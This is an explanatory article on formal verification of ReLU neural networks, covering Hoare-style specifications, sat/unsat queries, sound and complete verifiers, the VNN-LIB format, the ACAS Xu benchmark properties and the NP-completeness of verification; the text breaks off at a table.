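# Formal verification of deep neural networks and what its certificates guarantee

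## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. It grew out of program verification, a branch of computer science concerned with proving that software meets its specification. Interest in it comes mainly from uses where a wrong output can hurt somebody, such as aircraft software, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Engineers usually test such networks on examples, but a network can pass many tests and still fail on an untested input.

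The requirement is nearly always narrow, because nobody can fully specify what most networks should do. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, uses the example of a network that classifies pictures of animals. A mathematical definition of "this picture shows a dog" would be extremely hard to write, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. People can, for example, specify that an output never exceeds some limit, or that a small change to a picture does not change its label.

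### The network as a function

A trained network of the kind studied here is a fixed function. Training adjusts its internal numbers, and once training ends those numbers stay put, so the same input always gives the same output. The function works in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming values by fixed weights, adds the products together with one more fixed number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear step. The usual choice for that step is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

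ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU is active when the sum is positive, which it leaves unchanged, and inactive when the sum is negative, which it replaces with zero. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without this step, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Real networks have thousands or millions of weights. The following one has two inputs and two ReLUs, and is small enough to calculate by hand:

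y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1

The first unit has weights 1 and 1, the second has weights 1 and −1, all biases are zero, and the output y is the sum of the two units' results. Suppose we require y to stay below 2.5 for every input in the square.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
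| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### Why trying inputs is not enough

The output is below 2.5 at all six points, and testing more points doesn't change that. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, which has 201 × 201 = 40,401 points, the largest output is 2. Random sampling never gives an output above 2 either. But these tests don't prove that the output stays below 2.5 for every input.

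It isn't, because none of these evaluations rules out anything at the points in between. To see how badly that can go, add three more ReLUs to the output:

1000·ReLU(x1 − 0.501) − 2000·ReLU(x1 − 0.505) + 1000·ReLU(x1 − 0.509)

This extra term is zero except where x1 lies between 0.501 and 0.509, a strip that falls between two columns of the grid. The enlarged network therefore agrees with the original at all 40,401 grid points. At (0.505, 0) its output is 5.01.

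Those weights are contrived, but a network can behave unexpectedly without large weights. Bollig compares two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. One computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has untidy weights of the sort that training produces, and it gives 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). From these results alone, one would guess that it also computes the larger input, at least approximately. But at (0, −10), where the larger input is 0, it gives 10.061.

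Testing every possible point is impractical even for a network with two inputs. Over the real numbers, the square contains infinitely many points. A computer can represent only finitely many of them, but about 2.1 billion standard 32-bit numbers lie between −1 and 1, which makes roughly 4.5 × 10^18 pairs. Checking them all at a billion evaluations a second would take over 140 years. An image of a handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could take only two brightness values, there would be around 10^236 images to try.

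Programmers met this problem long before neural networks were common. According to *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), programmers of the day usually tried a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believed that it would always work. Edsger Dijkstra granted in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing is good at revealing bugs, but he called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence" and, like Hoare, wanted programs to be proved correct.

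### Preconditions and postconditions

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and Hoare supplied a form for one. Now known as a Hoare triple, it consists of a condition on the values before the program runs (the precondition), the program itself, and a condition on the values afterwards (the postcondition). It means that if the precondition is true at the start, the postcondition will be true at the end.

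Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, carries this form over to networks, with the network in the place of the program. For the small network above, the triple is:

{ −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 }  y ← N(x1, x2)  { y < 2.5 }

Here N stands for the network. The precondition defines the domain, the set of inputs the claim covers, and the postcondition is the test that every resulting output must pass. An input that meets the precondition but whose output fails the postcondition is a violating input, or counterexample. In a simpler example from Albarghouthi, the "network" adds 1 to x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The claim is false because x = 0.1 gives 1.1. Narrowing the precondition to x ≤ 0 makes the claim true without changing the function. Verification therefore always applies to the function together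 with the two conditions.

Hoare also gave rules for deriving new triples from proved ones. Under one of them, a proved triple remains true if we narrow its precondition or weaken its postcondition. A proof that y < 2.5 on the whole square therefore also covers every smaller region inside it, and establishes that y < 3. It doesn't cover inputs outside the square, and the bound fails at (2, 0), where the network outputs 4.

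Networks are easier to verify than ordinary programs in one respect. Hoare had to add the proviso that his notation describes a program's result only if the program stops, because a faulty loop may run forever. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024), part of a course on trustworthy machine learning, treats a network as a straight-line program, which has no loops. Every run goes through the same finite list of sums and ReLUs and ends. A proof therefore needs neither the proviso nor loop invariants, the conditions that a programmer normally has to work out by hand before anyone can prove something about a loop.

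### From "for all" to "there exists"

The triple makes a claim about every input in the domain, and it is hard to see how a computer could work through "every". The way round this is to turn the claim over. These two statements always have opposite truth values:

- For every x in the domain, the output N(x) meets the postcondition.
- There is an x in the domain whose output N(x) breaks the postcondition.

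A property holds for every input exactly when no input violates it. This equivalence comes from logic and is not specific to neural networks. Bollig's notes introduce "for all" as an abbreviation for "there does not exist a case where not".

Only the postcondition changes sign in the process. Albarghouthi writes the original claim as an implication: if the precondition holds and the network computes y from x, then the postcondition holds. An implication fails in just one situation, when everything before the "then" is true and what follows it is false. So the search is for an input that does satisfy the precondition, an output that the network really computes from it, and a postcondition that fails. For the small network the negation of y < 2.5 is y ≥ 2.5, and the question becomes whether any numbers satisfy all of the following at once:

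- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = a + b
- y ≥ 2.5

A verification query combines a network, a precondition and a negated postcondition into the question of whether any input satisfies both conditions. This form is useful because computer scientists have spent decades building solvers that take a list of constraints, such as a query, and either find values that satisfy them or show that none exist. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's shared query language a formal meaning in the same terms, defining a query as the question of whether, for the given networks, an input exists that makes every assertion true.

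The reversal confuses newcomers. A query file for the small network contains the line y ≥ 2.5, which describes the unwanted output, so the desired result is for the solver to report that the query has no solution.

### Sat, unsat and the answers in between

The two definite answers are sat and unsat, short for the logic terms satisfiable and unsatisfiable. Sat means that some input in the domain violates the requirement. Unsat means that no such input exists, which proves the requirement for every input in the domain.

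If the small network's postcondition is changed to y < 1.5, the query is sat. The input (1, 0) is enough to show this, since it lies in the square and gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(1) = 2, which is not below 1.5. With the original postcondition, y < 2.5, the query is unsat, but showing this requires an argument that covers the whole square, which the table of sample points does not provide.

A verifier, the program that tries to answer queries, may also fail to reach an answer. The SAT Competition's *Output Format*, which sets the rules for solvers of purely logical formulas, permits a third answer, "unknown", whenever the solver cannot tell. Network verifiers use the word in the same way. A timeout is an unknown result that occurs because the verifier ran out of time. An unknown result, including a timeout, is not evidence for or against the network. How often these results occur depends on the network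 and the time allowed. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), whose experiments allowed a leading verifier 45 seconds of search per query, the timeout rates in the main results ranged from 1% for networks that classify small images to 5% for TaxiNet, a network that helps to steer a taxiing aircraft.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it returns unsat only when no violating input exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns sat or unsat for every query.

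Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound because it never reports a proof. A program that always prints "unsat" counts as complete because it always returns a definite answer, but that answer carries no information about the network. It is harder to achieve both, or to combine soundness with as many definite answers as possible.

Many practical verifiers are sound but not complete because they calculate a limit that the output cannot exceed, rather than the exact outputs the network can produce. This limit may be higher than necessary. Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 2.5. If the verifier can show only that y never exceeds 3, it has to answer "unknown" even if the requirement is true. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*,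 describe how complete verifiers handle such cases by splitting the problem into smaller parts, calculating new limits for each, and continuing to split until they have an answer or run out of time. Completeness therefore guarantees an answer only if the verifier has unlimited time.

For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because a false unsat gives the engineer a guarantee that does not hold, while an unknown only leaves the question open. The scoring of VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, partly reflects this. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct sat or unsat answer earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

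### Checking an answer

A sat answer is much easier for an outsider to check than an unsat answer because it comes with the violating input. Anyone who has the network can run it on that input and look at the output. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the input, even if it was by luck. The contest organisers check sat answers this way, ignoring the output the tool reported and recomputing it from the submitted input.

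Even a million runs of the network cannot confirm an unsat answer, for the same reason that the grid of 40,401 points proved nothing. The contest's organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid violating input. A false unsat therefore goes undetected unless another tool finds an input that refutes it.

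Users must also trust the verifier, which is hard to justify. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proving them correct as commonly intractable. Some verifiers therefore produce an unsat certificate along with the answer. This certificate is a proof that a much smaller and simpler program, the proof checker, can check step by step.

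## How is a requirement written as a precondition and a postcondition?

The requirement y < 2.5 is a single inequality, but requirements for real networks take more, and small changes in their wording change what an unsat answer proves. A common example is local robustness, a requirement for classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories.

### Local robustness

A classifier computes one score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Changing a few pixels slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, can be enough to change that answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network locally robust at an input x̂ if every input within a chosen distance of x̂ gets the same label as x̂. They measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate. If ε (epsilon) is the chosen distance, the precondition for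 an image with n pixels is:

x̂_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x̂_i + ε, for every pixel i from 1 to n

These limits describe a box, a set in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, independent of the others. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the precondition should also keep every x_i in that range. Otherwise the verifier may return a counterexample with negative pixel values, which is not a valid image.

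The postcondition is that the original label c still scores higher than every other label, so y_c > y_j for every j other than c. These conditions are joined by "and", so the postcondition fails if any one of them fails. Its negation therefore joins the opposite conditions with "or", which means that at least one other label j has y_j ≥ y_c.

The small network from the previous section can serve as a three-class example if we keep its two ReLUs and replace their sum with three scores:

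a = ReLU(x1 + x2), b = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y0 = a, y1 = b, y2 = 0.5

At the input (0.6, 0.3) the scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, so the label is 0. For ε = 0.1, the query is whether any numbers satisfy these constraints together with the equations above:

- 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7 and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4
- y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y0

Inside this box, y0 is never below 0.7, y1 never exceeds 0.5, and y2 is always 0.5. No point satisfies the query, so it is unsat and the network is robust at this input for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.25, the box also contains (0.35, 0.05), where y0 is 0.4 and label 2 has the highest score, so the query is sat.

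A verifier can split the "or" into separate queries, one for each rival label, so a classifier with ten labels needs nine queries. The network is robust only if every query is unsat.

Some authors define robustness by the scores instead of the label. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives a formula in which a small change to the input may move the output by no more than a small fixed distance. A network can satisfy one definition and fail the other. In the box for ε = 0.1, the label never changes, but the score y0 rises from 0.9 to 1.1 at the corner (0.7, 0.4). If the scores may move by at most 0.1, the network fails the score definition.

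### The ACAS Xu networks

Some requirements, unlike local robustness, depend on what a network is for. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Engineers first built it as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Researchers then trained neural networks to replace the table, and these take up less than three megabytes.

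The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two only select which network to use. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine time values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees a second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the image classifiers above choose the class with the highest.

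Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. They wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advice, that the advice is uniform in regions where it should be, and that strong turns do not appear when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Two of Katz's coauthors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the table into a network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* counts nine properties rather than ten and credits them to the engineers who designed the software.

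| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Answers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" scores at most 1500 | 45 | 41 unsat, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 unsat, 35 sat |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear" is not the best option | 42 | 42 unsat |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear" is not the best option | 42 | 42 unsat |
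| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advice is "strong right" | 1 | unsat |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Advice is "clear" | 1 | unsat |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | sat |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice "weak right" | Advice is "strong left" | 1 | unsat |
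| 10 | Intruder far away | Advice is "clear" | 1 | unsat |

The short descriptions hide a lot of detail. In full, the precondition of property 3 is:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- the intruder's direction is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, which is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, or about 178 degrees, so the intruder is flying almost directly towards the aircraft
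- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet a second, and the intruder's at least 960

At these speeds the two aircraft would meet in less than a second. The requirement is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The negated postcondition is that the score for "clear" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, so this time the inequalities are joined by "and". An unsat answer proves that the network never advises "clear" in this situation, but not which turn it advises.

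Property 3 also leaves out some encounters nearly identical to ones it covers. Angles in ACAS Xu run from −π to π, so a relative heading of −3.12 radians is as close to head-on as one of 3.12, but the precondition includes only the positive one. A similar problem arises in Property 6 with the intruder's direction, so its precondition uses an "or". The direction must be between 0.7 and 3.141592 radians or between −3.141592 and −0.7, which covers everything except a cone of about 80 degrees in front of the aircraft.

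Property 1 covers intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres), with the aircraft flying at 1,145 feet a second or more and the intruder at 60 feet a second or less. It requires the score for "clear" to be at most 1500. A network can meet this requirement and still advise a turn, for example if "clear" scores 1400 and the turn scores 1300, because the advice is the option with the lowest score.

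A sat answer can also show that the requirement was wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so "clear" may not be a good option after a turn even when the intruder is distant. The input that violated property 8, however, revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

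The networks and properties are still used as a benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, the annual competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The only change is therefore that property 3 also applies to three networks that the original paper left out, those for a previous advisory of "clear" and at least 60 seconds until vertical separation ends.

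### The VNN-LIB file format

If every verifier had its own notation, somebody would have to rewrite these 186 queries for each one. VNN-LIB is the shared language that avoids this. A VNN-LIB file contains the constraints, and a separate file contains the network, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for storing trained networks. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the robustness query for the three-class example looks like this, after an opening line with the version number:

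```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0])
            (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The operator comes first and indices start at zero, so `(>= X[0] 0.5)` means that the first input is at least 0.5. The assertions describe an input that violates the requirement, so we want the answer to be unsat. This differs from programming, where "assert" normally states something that ought to be true.

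VNN-LIB has no way to write "for all", so users must negate the requirement by hand. Files also get long because every pixel needs its own limits. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives an example with 792 inputs and ten labels in which the one-line robustness formula becomes a couple of thousand lines. People normally generate such files with a program. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write the "for all" statement directly and apply it to a whole dataset of images.

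### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Version 1.0 was simpler and assumed one network with one input and one output, whose elements were represented by variables starting with X and Y. It had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Experts disagree about whether it could express linear arithmetic constraints. Ladner and colleagues say it could not, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

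Users worked around VNN-LIB's limits by moving part of the requirement into the network. One benchmark in the competition, LinearizeNN, compares the output of an aircraft taxiing controller with a linear formula in its inputs. The VNN-LIB file could not relate inputs to outputs, so the benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output side and another layer that calculates the formula. A benchmark on electric power grids builds sines and cosines into the network because the format lacked them. A mistake in the added layers would change the requirement even though the VNN-LIB file stayed the same. Roy and colleagues object to a similar practice, merging several networks into one before verification, partly because the merged file is not the one that people deploy.

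*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, and a query can now declare several networks, several inputs and outputs for each, and values from inside a network. A query also specifies the type of its numbers, such as 32-bit floating-point or 16-bit integer, and the two sides of a comparison must have the same type. The type `real` in the file above allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the computer that runs the network will round.

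Giving queries an exact meaning was harder, because a query refers to a network in another file and ONNX has no formal semantics, or exact mathematical definition of what its operations compute. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query in terms of what they call a network theory, which lists what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function that each stored network computes. They checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. This makes the query language precise, but the meaning of a particular query is only as precise as the description of ONNX used with it. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX had not announced a release date by 2026.

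Adoption of version 2.0 was quick. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and four in the second track came only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new files and used version 1.0 instead when a file contained something they didn't support.

### Requirements that compare two runs

Several useful requirements, called hyperproperties, can only be checked by comparing multiple runs of a network. Boetius and Leue use hyperproperties in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* to express requirements that apply to all potential inputs, including monotonicity and a form of fairness.

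Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output. Databases provide an example: some use a network to estimate how many records a search will return, and a larger input should give a larger estimate. For the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), we can ask whether y is monotonic in x1. The query needs two copies of the network:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X real [2])
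  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network M
  (equal-to N)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

Further assertions would keep both inputs in the square. A violation is now a pair of inputs in which the second has a larger x1, the same x2 and a smaller output. Raising x1 raises the sum inside both ReLUs, so no such pair exists and the query is unsat. If we swap the roles of x1 and x2, the query is sat, because going from (0, −1) to (0, 0) raises x2 but lowers y from 1 to 0.

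The line `(equal-to N)` means that both declarations refer to the same network file. In version 1.0, users had to build a single network containing both copies, and the verifier could not easily detect that they were copies. With this line, the verifier can reuse the limits it has worked out for one copy on the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make verification much faster.

Equivalence compares two different networks on the same input. Engineers need this when they retrain a network or compress it by rounding its weights. Suppose rounding changes one weight in the running example from 1 to 0.9:

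y′ = ReLU(0.9·x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The outputs never differ by more than 0.1 on the square. If the permitted difference is 0.1, the negated postcondition is "y − y′ > 0.1 or y′ − y > 0.1", and the query is unsat. If the permitted difference is 0.05, the input (1, 1) violates the requirement because the outputs are 2 and 1.9. Version 2.0 also has a declaration, `isomorphic-to`, for networks like these with the same structure and different weights.

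The 2026 competition included benchmarks of both kinds based on ACAS Xu, called "monotonic" and "isomorphic". Each has 50 queries and is available only in version 2.0. The organisers' report does not state which inputs and outputs the queries compare, because they had not yet received descriptions of the benchmarks when they wrote it.

Robustness also has a two-run version, called global robustness. Local robustness needs only one copy of the network because the label at x̂ is already known. Global robustness applies to every pair of nearby inputs, so neither label is known in advance and the network must be copied. The two labels cannot be required to match, because inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. Katz and colleagues instead required each output to change by no more than a fixed amount. Two copies have twice as many ReLUs, and the domain is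 no longer a small box, so in 2017 they could prove global robustness only for small networks. Another solution is to allow the label to change, but only where the network is not confident.

Individual fairness has much the same form. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes it as similar outcomes for inputs that are close together, and distinguishes it from counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same when a sensitive attribute changes. For example, a loan-approval network would violate counterfactual fairness if two applicants who differed only in sex got different decisions. The paper's verifier, also called NNV3, reports the share of inputs for which it can certify fairness. That figure applies only to the applicants checked, whereas an unsat answer to the two-copy query would cover every pair in the domain.

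### Choices that change the question

Whether an inequality is strict can change the result of a query. In the three-class example with ε = 0.2, the corner (0.4, 0.1) gives a tie, y0 = y2 = 0.5. The query is sat if the negated postcondition is "y1 ≥ y0 or y2 ≥ y0", but unsat if > replaces ≥. The right choice depends on how the software handles ties. If it picks the first of the equal scores, the label stays 0 and the tie is not an error. The same ambiguity appears in ACAS Xu, where the description of property 1 requires the score to be "below" a threshold but the formal definition requires it to be "at most 1500".

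Some tools do not support both strict and non-strict inequalities. The parser of Agate, one of the 2026 entrants, did not support strict ones. Replacing > with ≥ in a negated postcondition is safe because it only adds possible violations, so an unsat answer still proves the original requirement. Replacing ≥ with > can exclude a real violation, in which case an unsat answer would not prove the requirement.

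A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. The running example satisfies y ≤ 2 on the whole square, but if a checker allows errors of up to 0.0001, the input (1, 0), where y is exactly 2, counts as a violation. Earlier competitions allowed such a tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues point out that two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026, an input submitted as a counterexample had to meet the precondition exactly. If its output violated the requirement only because of a 0.0001 tolerance, the tool still got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's unsat answer.

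Many networks rescale their inputs, and ε has to be rescaled with them. A typical ε for small colour images is 2/255, which is two brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the network then subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides by 0.25, two brightness levels become 8/255. Someone who still writes 2/255 in the VNN-LIB file gets a box that reaches only half a brightness level in each direction. The only ordinary digital image in that box is the original, so an unsat answer would not verify the requirement for any other digital image.

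When inputs have different units, a single ε is even harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of an ACAS Xu network for values of ε up to 0.1. If the inputs were in feet and radians, an ε of 0.1 would allow a change of about an inch in the intruder's distance and nearly six degrees in its direction. If every input were first divided by its full range, it would allow about 6,000 feet and 36 degrees.

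The inputs that matter often do not form a box, but a benchmark may enclose them in one. The MetaRoom benchmark covers small camera movements along or around one axis. As the camera moves, all the pixels change together, so the possible images form a curve. The benchmark replaces this curve with a box that spans the lowest to the highest value each pixel reaches. SafeNLP, a benchmark for text classifiers, similarly draws a box around the lists of numbers that represent variants of a sentence. Both boxes can include inputs that no camera movement or sentence variant would produce.

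In the running example, suppose the only inputs that matter lie on the line from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). The output is 1 everywhere on the line, so the requirement y ≤ 1.2 holds. The smallest box around the line has x1 between 0 and 0.5 and x2 between 0.5 and 1. It includes the corner (0.5, 1), where the output is 1.5, so the query for the box is sat even though no input on the line violates the requirement. An unsat answer for the box would have proved the requirement for the line as well. Adding the constraint x1 + x2 = 1 to the query solves the problem here because it leaves only the line, but the curve of images from a moving camera has no such simple equation.

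## Why is the search for a violating input NP-complete?

Once someone has written a requirement as a query, a verifier must find an input that violates it or prove that none exists. No known algorithm does this quickly for every ReLU network, and there is reason to doubt that one exists, because the problem is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems that either all have fast algorithms or all lack them.

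### P, NP and coNP

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input. For a verification query, the length is roughly the number of digits needed to write the weights and the two conditions. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that time stays below some fixed power of the length, such as the cube. At length 100, the cube is a million, while the exponential 2^100 is about 10^30. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

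NP consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding a witness may take much longer than checking it. The classic example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true. The formula joins clauses with "and", each clause joins three literals with "or", and each literal is a variable or its negation. A choice that makes the formula true is a witness, since a program can check it clause by clause, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 choices to search.

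coNP is the mirror image of NP: every "no" has a short witness. "Is this formula false for every choice of values?" is a coNP problem, because a single choice that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, we can prove that another problem is NP-hard by showing that a polynomial-time program can translate every 3-SAT formula into an equivalent instance of that problem. Any polynomial-time algorithm for the new problem would then also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

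If P and NP were equal, every NP-complete problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Whether they are equal is still unknown. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026), a news report on the seven Millennium Prize Problems, stated on 29 November 2026 that nobody claimed to have solved P versus NP. Five days earlier, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate certain polynomials. The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks that P versus NP itself still needs new methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

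### A short witness for every sat query

To show that verification is in NP, we need a short witness for every sat query. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU is active or inactive. ReLUs complicate the query only because each has two cases, and the pattern fixes which case applies. For an active ReLU, the constraint a = ReLU(z) becomes a = z with z ≥ 0; for an inactive one, a = 0 with z ≤ 0.

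Take the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with the requirement y < 1.5. If we guess that both ReLUs are active, the query becomes:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0
- y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1
- y ≥ 1.5

The input (0.75, 0) meets all of these conditions. Linear constraints like these form a linear program, which known algorithms can solve in polynomial time. A checker that receives the pattern can therefore build the linear program, solve it and confirm that the query is sat. The pattern is short, with one yes-or-no entry per ReLU, or 300 entries for an ACAS Xu network.

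Every violating input has an activation pattern and solves the linear program for that pattern. Conversely, any solution of one of these linear programs contains a violating input. A neuron whose input sum is exactly zero can be counted as active or inactive, because it outputs zero either way. If the negated postcondition contains an "or", as in a robustness query, the witness must also record which alternative holds.

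If one guess fails, a violating input may still exist under another pattern. For example, guessing that both ReLUs are inactive gives y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. An algorithm that can't guess can try all the patterns, which is practical if there are few of them. Ten ReLUs have 1,024 patterns, so the algorithm solves at most 1,024 linear programs. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, regardless of the number of inputs.

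A proof can use the violating input itself as the witness, since anyone can run the network on it. The proof must then also show that whenever a violating input exists, there is one made of reasonably short fractions. This extra step is needed because a witness must be short, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. If networks could square numbers, for example, the only positive input with an output of exactly 2 might be √2, which nobody can write out in full.

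Sälzer and Lange (2022) give this argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. The linear program for the right activation pattern is only slightly longer than the query, so if a violating input exists, a short one does too.

Deep networks can still need inputs that take many digits to write. If each of 100 layers doubles its value, the output is 2^100 times the input, so only the input 1/2^100 gives exactly 1. Its denominator has 31 decimal digits, far more than any single weight in the network, but the number of digits grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

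### Turning a formula into a network

The proof of hardness translates a 3-SAT formula into a query that is sat exactly when the formula has a solution. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The variable as a literal has the value x, and its negation has the value 1 − x. For each clause, the network adds up the values of the literals to get a sum s. The clause then contributes this amount to the first output, y1:

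1 − ReLU(1 − s)

A clause contributes 1 if s is at least 1, and s otherwise. When all inputs are 0 or 1, s is the number of true literals in the clause, so a true clause contributes 1 and a false clause contributes 0. For a formula with m clauses, y1 therefore equals m exactly when the formula is true.

This leaves the inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. The precondition can keep each input between 0 and 1, but linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot exclude the middle of an interval while keeping both ends. The network does this with a second output, y2, to which each variable contributes:

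ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This term equals x up to x = 1/2 and 1 − x from there on. It is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the condition y2 ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1.

The full query is whether any inputs between 0 and 1 give y1 ≥ m and y2 ≤ 0. A solution of the formula gives such inputs. Conversely, if inputs meet both conditions, each input must be 0 or 1 and each of the m clauses must contribute its maximum of 1, so the inputs are a solution of the formula. The network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the translation is fast.

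The following formula shows why the second output is necessary:

(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B) and (not A or not B)

The clauses have two literals each, but repeating one of them would make three without changing the meaning. The formula has no solution, because each of the four choices of values makes one clause false. With x1 for A and x2 for B, the first output is:

y1 = 4 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

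| (x1, x2) | A or B | A or not B | not A or B | not A or not B | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
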